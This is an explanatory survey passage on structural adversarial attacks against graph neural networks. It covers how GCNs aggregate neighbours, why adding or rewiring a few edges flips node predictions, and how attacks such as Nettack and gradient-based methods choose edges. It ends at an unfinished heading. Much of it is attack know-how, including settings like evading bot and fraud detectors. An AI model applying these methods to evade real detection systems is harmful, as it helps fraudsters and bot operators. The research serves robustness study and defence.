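# Structural attacks on graph neural networks: rewiring a node's neighbourhood to evade classification

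## How does a graph neural network classify a node, and what can an attacker change?

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge means that one paper cites the other. In a social network, the nodes are accounts, and the edges are friendships or follows. Node classification assigns a class to each node, such as the topic of a paper, or whether a person or a bot runs an account. Graph neural networks (GNNs) are a standard tool for this task. A GNN computes a representation of each node from its own features and those of the nodes connected to it, then uses that representation to predict the node's class.

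A structural attack exploits this dependence on neighbours. The attacker adds or removes edges until the model gives a node a different class, without changing the model or the node's own features. Research on the problem began with two papers that appeared almost at the same time. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced the attack algorithm Nettack. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) trained an attacking program by rewarding it whenever the model gave a wrong classification.

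Edges are often the easiest part of a graph to fake. Dai and colleagues gave the example of a credit-scoring model that rates people partly by their connections, where a criminal can connect to people with good credit on Facebook or LinkedIn. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) makes the same point about bank fraud, where an attacker can simulate a batch of transactions (edges) much more easily than change a customer's recorded age (a feature). Social networks are another likely setting for these attacks because, according to *RoBCtrl* (2025), platforms' bot detectors widely rely on GNNs.

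### From features and edges to a predicted class

Cora, a small citation network, has been a test case since the field began. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a version with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics. Each paper has 1,433 features that record which words it contains. Training uses the labels of only 20 papers per topic, 140 in all, and the model must predict the topics of the rest.

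Two matrices hold these data. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with $A_{uv}=1$ if a link joins papers $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations, so $A$ is symmetric. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for every paper and a column for every word.

Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the simplest GNN in wide use and the usual undefended baseline in work on attacks. Each of its layers computes

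$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-\frac12}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-\frac12}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}=X$ contains the node features. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights learned in training, which all nodes share. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra link from every node to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own representation. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ contains each node's degree (its number of edges) plus one. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

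The matrix $\hat A = \tilde D^{-\frac12}\tilde A\tilde D^{-\frac12}$ mixes each node's representation with those of its neighbours. For two linked nodes with degrees $d_u$ and $d_v$, its entry is $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, so a neighbour with few links counts for more than a neighbour with many. Suppose a paper has two links, one to a paper with no other links and one to a paper with seven links in total. The paper's own representation enters with weight 1/3, the first neighbour's with about 0.41 and the second's with about 0.20. Adding an edge brings in a new message and reduces the weights of the existing ones. If the paper is linked to a third paper that had no links before, the new neighbour enters with weight 0.35, and the three older weights drop to 0.25, 0.35 and 0.18.

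*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes GNN layers by separating where information moves from what information moves. In a GCN, $\hat A$ determines where it moves and $H^{(l)}W^{(l)}$ determines what moves. A structural attack changes $\hat A$, while a feature attack changes $X$.

Kipf and Welling stacked two layers and ended with a softmax, a function that turns each node's scores into probabilities that add up to one:

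$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right).$$

The model assigns each node the class with the highest probability in that node's row of $Z$. The weights do not depend on the particular edges, so the trained model accepts any adjacency matrix for these papers, including one an attacker has edited.

The number of layers limits how far away a change can be and still affect a node's classification. After one layer, a node's representation contains features from its direct neighbours. The second layer mixes in those neighbours' representations, which by then contain features from *their* neighbours. With $k$ layers, features travel at most $k$ steps, and the nodes within that distance form the $k$-hop neighbourhood. In matrix terms, two layers without the ReLU multiply $X$ by $\hat A^2$, whose entry for two nodes is zero unless a path of at most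 two edges joins them. A GCN has a small exception to this limit because its mixing weights depend on degrees. A new edge from a node $k$ steps away to a node farther out changes the nearer node's degree, and hence its weight, even though the farther node's features stay out of reach.

Replacing $\hat A$ with the identity matrix removes the edges from the calculation and leaves an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP), which classifies each paper by its words alone. Edge changes cannot affect an MLP, but ignoring the edges lowers accuracy. In a comparison in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network without edges reached 55.9% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for a two-layer GCN.

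### Homophily, margins and unseen nodes

Edges help this much on citation networks because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. The general name for this tendency is homophily, and a common measure of it is the share of edges whose two ends have the same class:

$$h = \frac{|\{(u,v)\in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $y_u$ the class of node $u$. The opposite tendency is heterophily. A high $h$ can mislead when one class dominates: if 90% of nodes belong to one of two classes, edges drawn at random already give $h \approx 0.82$. Kipf and Welling themselves warned that edges need not signal similarity, and gave this as a reason to let the network learn from the graph instead of forcing linked nodes towards the same label. Experiments on attacks now cover both cases. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, count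 Cora and two other citation networks as homophilous, and the graphs Squirrel and Chameleon as heterophilous.

To say how close a node is to a wrong answer, researchers use the classification margin. Ngo and colleagues define it for a node $v$ with true class $y$ as

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c\neq y} g(v)_c,$$

where $g(v)_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. If a model gives a paper a probability of 0.6 for its true topic and 0.3 for the runner-up, the margin is 0.3. A negative margin means that the model has misclassified the node. Some papers compute the margin from the raw scores before the softmax. This changes its size but not its sign, because the softmax keeps the order of the classes.

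In transductive learning, the training graph already contains the test nodes, with their features and edges but without their labels. Cora is usually used this way. In inductive learning, the test nodes join the graph only after training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that an attack at test time is strictly speaking inductive even on a transductive benchmark, since the edited graph is new to the model. This affects how far one can trust a defence, because a model that has memorised the clean graph can look robust without being so.

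### The evasion problem

An evasion attack changes the input of a model whose training is over. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\tilde A\,\in\,\Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\, y\right), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(A,X),\, y\right).$$

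The model $f$ has parameters $\theta^*$, which come from training on the clean graph $A$ and stay fixed. The attacker looks for an edited adjacency matrix $\tilde A$ that makes the attack loss as large as possible. For a single target node, the attack loss can be the negative of the margin, in which case the attack succeeds as soon as the loss rises above zero. The set $\Phi(A)$ contains the graphs that the attacker may produce,

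$$\Phi(A) = \{\tilde A : \|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta\},$$

where $\tilde A$ must also be a symmetric matrix of zeros and ones. The expression $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. Flipping one edge, which means adding it if it is absent and deleting it if it is present, changes two entries of a symmetric matrix, so $\Delta$ is the number of flips in the budget.

Dai and colleagues instead required the edited graph to be equivalent to the original for the purpose of classification, so that the attacker fools the model rather than changing the correct answer. They could check this directly on artificial graphs, where a simple program gives the true class. On real data, they substituted a limit of a few changes close to the target. Most later work uses a budget as a similar substitute, but a small number of flips does not by itself show that the correct answer is unchanged.

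The attacker's choices are discrete, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of edges they can flip. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so an attacker with one flip could try them all, but two flips allow about 6.7 trillion combinations. Attacks with larger budgets therefore rely on approximate searches, which can fail even when a successful attack exists.

Studies set the attacker's budget, the number of changes allowed, in different ways. Ngo and colleagues report results for a single change. Zügner and colleagues allowed the target node's degree plus two, because nodes with many neighbours are harder to move. Mujkanovic and colleagues used the target's full degree for local attacks, which aim at one node, and 5% of all edges for global attacks, which aim at the whole test set. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, lowered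 a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 78% to 41% with a global budget of 5%. Gosch and colleagues point out that such global budgets commonly exceeded the average degree a hundredfold or more, which left room to replace the entire neighbourhoods of many nodes.

A poisoning attack edits the graph before training, so $\theta^*$ is learned from $\tilde A$ and changes with every edit the attacker considers. This makes the optimisation harder, and the attacker must be able to tamper with the training data, not just the input to a trained model.

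### Which edges, and through which nodes

The most limited structural attacks only delete edges. Dai and colleagues attacked node classifiers by deleting a single edge within two steps of the target. Deleting the best possible edge for each target lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 70.7%. In a task to detect abnormal transactions on an e-commerce graph with 2.4 million nodes, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.2%. Adding edges gives the attacker far more choice, because most pairs of nodes in a sparse graph are not connected.

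Rewiring, in a loose sense, means replacing existing edges with others, and *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (2019) built an attack on such an operation. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition, in which each operation deletes one of the target's edges and adds another of the same type, so that the target's degree stays the same. This is meant to conceal the attack, since a sudden change in a node's number of connections might attract notice. In a GCN, keeping the degree constant also means that the target's untouched neighbours keep exactly the weights they had, so the attack works purely by exchanging one message for another.

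In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes, chooses their features and connects them to the graph, leaving every existing edge in place. *S-GAP* (2026) defines the attack so that each new edge must have at least one injected node as an endpoint. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) cites a 2020 argument that this is the more realistic threat, since opening a fake account is easier than altering links between other people's accounts. In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023) tested node injection on bot detection by connecting one new bot to a bot they wanted to hide. The detector then classified the original bot as human in more than 73% of cases and flagged fewer than 13% of the new bots.

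The attacker need not control the target either. Zügner and colleagues allow an edge to change only if at least one of its ends is an attacker node. In a direct attack, the target itself is the attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls only other nodes, such as a few hijacked accounts among the target's friends. Changing their edges can still affect the target because a two-layer model also uses the target's neighbours' neighbours, but the effect is much weaker. A GCN classified 90% of the chosen Cora targets correctly before the attack, 1% after direct attacks, and 67% after influencer attacks through five neighbours. Zügner and colleagues retrained the models after the attack to get these figures, and Nettack could change features as well as edges, but influencer attacks were also weaker when the model stayed fixed.

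### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each edge affects the loss. A grey-box attacker has only the training data and labels, but can use them to train a substitute model, called a surrogate. The attacker computes the attack on the surrogate and then uses the result against the real model, which is called a transfer attack. A black-box attacker knows neither the parameters nor the architecture.

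Papers use "black-box" for attackers with different knowledge and access. Dai and colleagues' "practical" black-box attacker can query the model and see its predictions, while their "restricted" one can query it only about examples other than those under attack. In *PEANUT* (2026), the attacker has no training data but sees the model's numerical outputs. In *S-GAP*, the attacker has the training labels and the clean graph but cannot query the model, a setting Ngo and colleagues would class as grey-box. Gao and colleagues' attacker also lacks access to most of the graph.

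| Black-box attacker in | View of the data | View of the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues ("practical") | the graph under attack | predicted classes, sometimes with confidence |
| *PEANUT* | no training data | scores for each node |
| *S-GAP* | clean graph and training labels | none |
| Gao and colleagues | the targets' own edges and true classes; features of targets, neighbours and candidate neighbours | none |

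"Targeted" is similarly ambiguous. Ngo and colleagues use it for attacks on chosen nodes rather than the whole graph. In *S-GAP*, an "untargeted" attack also has a chosen victim node, but it succeeds if the node is assigned any wrong class. Success rates from two papers are comparable only if the attacker's access and goal are the same in both.

How much an attacker should be assumed to know depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue for white-box attacks for measuring a model's robustness, because every successful attack lowers the upper bound on that robustness, and a stronger attacker brings the bound closer to the true value. They concede that a real adversary is unlikely to know everything. Ngo and colleagues chose the grey-box setting for their benchmark as a compromise between realism and diagnostic value.

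## Why can a few changed edges flip a prediction?

A GNN averages over a node's neighbours, so each neighbour has a large effect on the result when there are few of them. Suppose a node's own features give it a score of +0.5, each of its neighbours scores +1, and the model averages all these scores with equal weight. The model puts the node in class A if the mean is positive and class B if it is negative. An attacker can lower the mean by adding neighbours that score −1, or by swapping an existing neighbour for one that does.

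With two neighbours, the scores add up to 2.5. Each neighbour the attacker adds lowers the sum by 1, so three additions bring it to −0.5 and flip the prediction. Replacing a neighbour that scores +1 with one that scores −1 lowers the sum by 2, so two swaps are enough. With ten neighbours, the sum starts at 10.5, and the attacker needs eleven additions or six swaps.

| | Two neighbours | Ten neighbours |
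|---|---|---|
| Mean before the attack | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Added neighbours scoring −1 needed to flip it | 3 | 11 |
| Swaps needed | 2 | 6 |
| Added neighbours scoring −3 needed | 1 | 4 |

### Few neighbours, or one extreme neighbour

Adding one neighbour that scores −1 lowers the two-neighbour node's mean from 0.83 to 0.38, but the ten-neighbour node's only from 0.95 to 0.79. In this example, a node with $d$ neighbours keeps its predicted class after $d$ such additions and flips at the next one. The budget that Zügner and colleagues allowed, the target's degree plus two, would therefore always be enough to flip the prediction here.

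A swap does more than an addition because it also removes support for the correct class. It also uses more of the budget if the budget counts edge flips, since two swaps take four flips and three additions take three. Swapping is worthwhile when the budget counts each swap as one operation, or when the attacker wants to keep the node's degree unchanged.

In a GCN, the new neighbour's degree also matters. If an attacker adds a third neighbour to a node that had two, the new neighbour has a weight of 0.35 in the node's average if it has no other links, but only 0.07 if it already has 49. An attacker therefore does best by connecting a target with few links to another node with few links.

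In experiments, low-degree nodes are easier targets. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) observed this across several attacks in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of the best-connected nodes, even without a defence. Tse (2025) notes in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* that defences also tend to protect low-degree nodes less well.

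The last row of the table shows a different weakness, where a single neighbour scoring −3 outweighs the node's own score and those of both original neighbours. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) analyse this in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* using the breakdown point, a measure from robust statistics. The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can push an output arbitrarily far from its original value. One extra value is enough to do this to a mean over $n$ values, so its breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible. The breakdown point of a median is 1/2. In the example, the median of 0.5, 1, 1 and −3 is 0.75, so the node stays in class A.

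No real node has an infinite score, so the breakdown point describes only an extreme case. Chen and colleagues tested real graphs by training a two-layer GCN and trying every possible change to a single edge at every node. Adding the right edge changed the predicted class of 79.6% of nodes on Cora and 84.7% on Citeseer, another citation network. One of the Cora nodes that flipped had twelve neighbours, and every node within two steps of it belonged to the same class as it did.

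These figures are much higher than those from practical attacks. With one change per target, the best attack that Ngo and colleagues tested fooled a GCN on 32% of the Cora targets. Ngo and colleagues had to choose edges using a surrogate, while Chen and colleagues could check every edge on the model itself. The targets also differed, since Ngo and colleagues deliberately included the nodes with the highest degrees and the largest margins. So a damaging edge can exist for most nodes even though a given attack often fails to find it.

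### Why distant changes usually matter less

A two-layer GNN averages twice, which lets nodes two steps away affect the target. Suppose every node has two neighbours, and ignore the learned weights and the ReLU. After two rounds of averaging, the target's own score has weight 3/9, each direct neighbour has weight 2/9, and each node two steps away has weight 1/9. A direct neighbour counts for more because its score reaches the target by two routes. It enters the target's average in the first round, and it is also part of the neighbour's own average, which the target takes in during the second. A node two steps away has only the route through the neighbour between them. If that neighbour has degree $d_u$ and the target has degree $d_v$, the weight is

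$$\frac{1}{d_v+1}\cdot\frac{1}{d_u+1}.$$

These weights are also the probabilities of ending at each node after a two-step random walk from the target, where each step picks uniformly among the current node and its neighbours. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (2018) similarly proves that, in expectation, the influence of other nodes on a node's representation in a $k$-layer GCN follows a $k$-step random walk.

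Now suppose the attacker adds one new node with a single link. The new node gets a weight of 3/16 (about 0.19) if it is attached directly to the target, and 1/12 (about 0.08) if it is attached to one of the target's neighbours. If the target again scores +0.5 and all the other original nodes score +1, the new node must score below −3.4 to flip the target directly, and below −9.2 to flip it through the neighbour. This fits the results of Zügner and colleagues, whose influencer attacks were far weaker than their direct ones.

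A node's weight depends on its number of routes to the target as well as its distance. A node two steps away that is linked to both of the target's neighbours has two routes, so its weight doubles to 2/9, the same as a direct neighbour's. Chen and colleagues also point out that an edge that badly distorts a neighbour's representation passes the distortion on to the target.

### Which neighbours do the damage

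In the example, the attacker simply had neighbours with negative scores to hand. On a real graph the attacker must know which nodes will have that effect. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, worked this out for a simplified GNN with two layers and no ReLU,

$$Z = \bar A_s^2 X W,$$

where $\bar A_s$ replaces each node's representation with the plain average of its own and its neighbours'.

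Their theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- Each node's features point to its true class, with the same amount of uniform noise everywhere.
- A fraction $h$ of every node's neighbours share its class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes.
- The nodes around the training nodes all have the same degree $d$.
- The weights $W$ fit the clean training data perfectly.
- The attacker makes one change, and this change does not dilute the weights of the existing edges.

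Zhu and colleagues call the node at the other end of the changed edge the *gambit* node, and write its degree as $d_a$.

On a homophilous graph, the attack loss (the negative of the margin) rises only if the attacker adds a neighbour of another class or removes one of the same class. Precisely, the graph's homophily $h$ must be at least $1/|\mathcal Y|$, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes. Random wiring would give a homophily of $1/|\mathcal Y|$ if all classes were equally large.

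A few changed edges can flip a prediction because, over two layers, each new neighbour contributes both its own features and the average of its neighbours' features. On a homophilous graph, both tend to resemble the new neighbour's class, so they support the correct prediction if the new neighbour shares the target's class and work against it otherwise. Even so, many edges between classes are too weak to flip a prediction.

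On a heterophilous graph, most neighbours of the node newly linked to the target belong to other classes than that node, so its own features and those of its neighbours pull the prediction in opposite directions. If the linked node has few neighbours, its own features dominate, and linking the target to a node of another class still does harm. If it has many, their average can dominate. Linking the target to a node of its *own* class then does harm, because it brings in features of other classes from the linked node's neighbours.

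This reversal requires well-connected nodes at both ends of the edge. The target's degree must exceed $|\mathcal Y|-2$, and the gambit's degree must satisfy

$$d_a \ge \frac{(d+2)(|\mathcal Y|-1)}{d-|\mathcal Y|+2}.$$

Even then, the rule reverses only if $h$, the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its class, is low enough. With five classes, a target of degree 10 and a gambit of degree 50, $h$ must be below 11%.

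The theorems are more reliable about the direction of the effect than about its size. The proof gives the new edge a weight of $1/(d_a+1)$, which depends on the gambit's degree, but in a plain average the weight would depend on the target's degree. Using the target's degree instead would leave the direction unchanged but alter how strongly each node's degree matters.

Zhu and colleagues compared the theory with the changes made by Nettack, Zügner and colleagues' attack, when it was limited to one edge per target. They used three homophilous citation networks and two other graphs: FB100, a Facebook network with two classes and $h=0.53$, and Snap Patents, a graph of patents with five classes and $h=0.13$. On the citation networks, every successful attack reduced homophily. Only 50% of the successful attacks on FB100 and 65% on Snap joined nodes whose true classes differed. In the remaining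 cases, the GCN had already misclassified the gambit, so the two nodes still had different *predicted* classes. Almost all gambits on these two graphs had one or two neighbours and none had more than five, so the reversal never applied.

This agreement arises partly because Nettack chooses its edges with a linear two-layer surrogate very similar to the model in the theorems. Nettack can also be a poor guide to attacks on heterophilous graphs. On Squirrel, Ngo and colleagues found that one change by Nettack fooled a GCN on 2% of targets, while one change by PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack built for large graphs, fooled it on 70%. Stronger attacks may well use other kinds of edges on heterophilous graphs.

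Heterophilous graphs can be easier or harder to attack than homophilous ones, depending on the number of changes. Across seven attacks and four undefended models, one change caused an average of 34% of targets to be misclassified on the heterophilous graphs and 28% on the homophilous ones. With five changes, the averages were 47% on the heterophilous graphs and 52% on the homophilous ones.

### Separating a node's own representation from its neighbours'

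Changing a node's edges alters the messages it receives from its neighbours but not its own features. A GCN averages the two together, so many new neighbours outweigh the node's own features. Zhu and colleagues proposed aggregating the two separately. Some of them had previously shown that this design improves accuracy on heterophilous graphs.

Suppose that, in the running example, the node's own score counts for half of the total and the mean of its neighbours' scores for the other half. An attacker must now add seven neighbours scoring −1, instead of three, to flip the two-neighbour node, and adding a single neighbour scoring −3 no longer flips it. Two swaps still do, because they replace both neighbours, which then contribute −0.5 against the node's own +0.25. For a single layer of their simplified model on a homophilous graph, Zhu and colleagues proved that giving the node's own representation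 more weight than its share in the ordinary average always reduces the damage from a harmful change.

Several models already have this design. GraphSAGE learns separate weights for a node's own representation and the mean of its neighbours'. APPNP classifies each node by its features alone, then repeatedly averages these predictions over the graph, mixing the original prediction back in at every step. The table shows the accuracy of these and other models on the citation network Pubmed, before and after a test-time attack by Nettack with a budget equal to each target's degree. All of them use the separated design except the GCN and the MLP, which ignores edges.

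| Model | Accuracy on clean graph | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0% | 5.6% |
| GPR-GNN | 85.6% | 15.6% |
| FAGCN | 86.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 84.4% | 34.4% |
| H2GCN | 87.8% | 46.7% |
| CPGNN | 82.8% | 60.0% |
| APPNP | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| MLP | 86.1% | 86.1% |

Every model with the separated design did better than the GCN, by 10 to 76 percentage points. None matched the MLP under attack, and on these targets the edges had added little accuracy even before the attack. The comparison also favours the alternatives, since Nettack computed its changes on a GCN-like surrogate. An attack designed for APPNP might find edges that hurt APPNP more. Ngo and colleagues found that PR-BCD, which used a GCN as its surrogate, lost much of its advantage on models that differed from the GCN.

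A model can be accurate on heterophilous graphs and still be vulnerable to structural attacks. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *EvenNet* that models such as GPR-GNN learn from the training graph how to use neighbours at each distance, so an attack that changes the graph's homophily can make what they learned misleading. For example, a model trained on a network of friends would mistake enemies for friends on a network whose edges mean dislike. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes a later analysis of GCNs on heterophilous graphs, which likewise identifies their main weakness as a mismatch between the training structure and the structure they are later applied to.

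### Adding edges or deleting them

In the running example, adding a neighbour that scores −1 and deleting one that scores +1 both lower the sum by 1, but the addition lowers the mean more. It takes the two-neighbour node's mean to 0.38, while the deletion takes it only to 0.75 because the sum is divided by fewer scores. The number of existing neighbours also limits deletions. Even with both neighbours gone, the node still has its own score of +0.5 and stays in class A.

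Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, derive the same asymmetry from a simple vote. If $n_1$ neighbours belong to the node's class and a smaller number $n_2$ to another, the model's confidence in the right class is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. Adding an opposing edge with a small weight $\delta$, or weakening a supporting edge by $\delta$, gives

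$$\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta}.$$

For small $\delta$, adding an edge to an opposing node lowers confidence $n_1/n_2$ times as much as weakening an edge to a supporting one. With eight supporting neighbours and two opposing ones, the ratio is four. If all neighbours agree, weakening one edge changes nothing. A gradient-based attack therefore tends to add edges between classes. The theorems of Zhu and colleagues do not show this difference because they hold the existing weights fixed, which makes the two changes equally harmful.

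The exhaustive test by Chen and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that adding edges is more effective than deleting them. Deleting one edge changed the prediction for about 14% of nodes on both Cora and Citeseer, compared with roughly 80% and 85% for adding one. Allowing either kind of change flipped no more nodes than additions alone, so deletion never succeeded where addition failed. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, at least 99% of Nettack's successful changes on each of the five graphs were additions. Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani (2023), in *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, also found that adding edges between classes did more harm than deleting edges within a class. They tested this with a test-time attack on a GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT (a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour).

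Poisoning attacks show a similar pattern. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) counted the changes made by several attacks and found that they added more edges than they deleted. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), most inserted edges joined nodes of different classes, and most deleted edges joined nodes of the same class. The strongest attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues found against each of their models, including the defended ones, also mostly added edges. However, a defence that discards suspicious new edges can make deletions more attractive to an attacker.

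Adding edges is also often easier in practice than removing them. *EDoG* (2022) gives the example of an author who can cite any paper but cannot remove citations from other people's papers.

Deleting edges can also help an attacker. Wu and colleagues describe a Nettack attack on a paper with three links in Cora-ML, a variant of Cora. The attack deleted a link to a paper that shared some words with the target, then added links to two papers that shared none. An attacker can also avoid attention by changing homophily less, though the attack then does less damage. Liu and colleagues ran a poisoning attack on Cora that lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.7% to 68.7% and reduced homophily from 0.744 to 0.702. When they penalised the attack for changing homophily, homophily fell only to 0.727 and accuracy fell to 72.9%, about two thirds of the original drop in accuracy.

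Attacks on other tasks do not necessarily favour edges between groups. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) examined models that assign one class to a whole graph, using a dataset whose graphs contain distinct communities. Attacks on a GCN tended to break these communities up. Attacks on GIN, a GNN that sums the messages from a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, tended to strengthen the communities by adding edges within them and deleting edges between them.

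## How does an attack choose which edges to change?

Chen and colleagues tried every possible change on the trained model, which is practical only when the attack can change only one edge. Even then, the number of possible flips grows with the square of the number of nodes. Cora-ML, with 2,810 papers, has 3.9 million pairs of nodes, and ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, has 14 billion.

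Scoring each pair once and taking the best ones is not reliable either, because the effect of a flip depends on the other flips. In the earlier example, a node with a score of +0.5 has two neighbours that score +1. Adding a neighbour that scores −1 lowers the mean by 0.46, but a second one lowers it by only 0.28 and a third by 0.18.

Two flips can also have an effect together that neither has alone. Suppose node $a$ supports the target's correct class but is too far from the target to affect its prediction. Linking the target to $a$ strengthens the correct prediction, and linking $a$ to a node $b$ with an extreme score leaves the target unaffected. Together, the two links bring $b$ within two steps of the target and can change the prediction. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of flips on Cora-ML with a two-layer GCN. For each node, they found pairs that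 moved the loss one way when each flip was made alone and the opposite way when both were made.

### One flip at a time

A greedy attack finds the best single flip, applies it, and then looks for the best flip on the edited graph. Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues, works this way:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, so the two weight matrices merge into one matrix $W$, and the class scores are $\hat A^2XW$.
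2. List the allowed flips. Each must have an attacker node at one end and pass a test that keeps the graph's degree distribution close to the original.
3. For each allowed flip, compute the surrogate's loss on the graph with that flip made. For a target $v$ with original class $y$, the loss is
$$\mathcal L_s = \max_{c\ne y}\,[\hat A^2XW]_{vc} - [\hat A^2XW]_{vy},$$
which is the negative of the classification margin in raw scores.
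4. Make the flip with the highest loss, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Nettack can also change features, in which case it makes whichever edge or feature change gives the higher loss.

Step 3 would be slow if Nettack had to recompute $\hat A^2$ for every candidate. The matrix $XW$ stays fixed when only edges change, so Nettack needs only the target's row of $\hat A^2$. Write $\tilde d$ for a node's degree plus one, and $a_{vu}$ for an entry of the adjacency matrix. For a node $u$ other than the target, the entry is

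$$[\hat A^2]_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_u}}\left(\frac{a_{vu}}{\tilde d_v}+\frac{a_{vu}}{\tilde d_u}+\sum_k\frac{a_{vk}\,a_{ku}}{\tilde d_k}\right).$$

The first two terms come from a direct link between $v$ and $u$, and the sum runs over the neighbours they share. Flipping the edge between $m$ and $n$ changes only that edge and the two nodes' degrees, so at most two terms of the sum change and Nettack can update each entry in constant time. Nettack also computes the exact effect of each flip on the surrogate, which a gradient only estimates. When Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with actual changes in the loss, the gradients were often far off and sometimes had the wrong sign.

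The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN classified correctly in their 2018 experiments. They chose 40 correctly classified targets in each of five data splits: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 at random. The budget was again the target's degree plus two. The random attack linked the target to random nodes of other classes. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

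| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient-based | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |

These figures come from GCNs that Zügner and colleagues retrained on the edited graph, but direct attacks were also highly successful against a fixed model. Well-connected targets were only slightly harder to attack. Among those with at least 100 neighbours, only 5% were still classified correctly, although the budget for these nodes also exceeded 100 changes. The edits worked less well on a different architecture, the Column Network, which still classified 17% of targets correctly on Cora-ML and 47% on PolBlogs.

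Nettack finds the best next flip for its surrogate, which may not be the best for the real model. The *greedy brute force* attack that Mujkanovic and colleagues used on single nodes follows the same loop but tests every flip on the real model. A direct attack on Cora-ML takes 2,809 forward passes (runs of the model) to choose each flip, one for every other node. The attack needs no gradients, so it still works when a defence makes them useless. It always finds the best flip when the budget is one, but with a larger budget it can miss the best combination because it never undoes an earlier choice.

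The *fast gradient attack* (FGA) needs far less computation because it uses only one gradient, the derivative of the attack loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. An absent edge with a large positive value is a candidate for addition, and an existing edge with a large negative value is a candidate for deletion. FGA ranks all node pairs this way and flips the top ones at once, up to its budget.

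This ranking has two sources of error. The derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, while a flip changes the weight from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In the two-neighbour example, the derivative predicts that adding a neighbour scoring −1 will lower the mean by 0.61, but the actual drop is 0.46. FGA also computes all its derivatives on the clean graph, so the ranking doesn't account for how one flip changes the effect of another. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend FGA mainly for quick tests while designing a stronger attack.

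Recomputing the gradient after each flip reduces the second error. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) describes PGA, which does this and can make several flips per round to save time. SGA, the attack in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), computes gradients only inside a subgraph around the target. When a new edge brings more nodes within reach, SGA adds them to the subgraph.

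An attack on a single target can ignore most pairs of nodes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that one end of a useful flip must lie in the target's $k$-hop neighbourhood. The computation needed for the search can therefore grow in proportion to the size of the graph instead of its square.

Greedy attacks are convenient for experiments because one run with a budget of ten edge flips also gives the attack for every smaller budget. The first three flips, for example, are the ones the attack would have chosen with a budget of three.

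### Treating flips as probabilities

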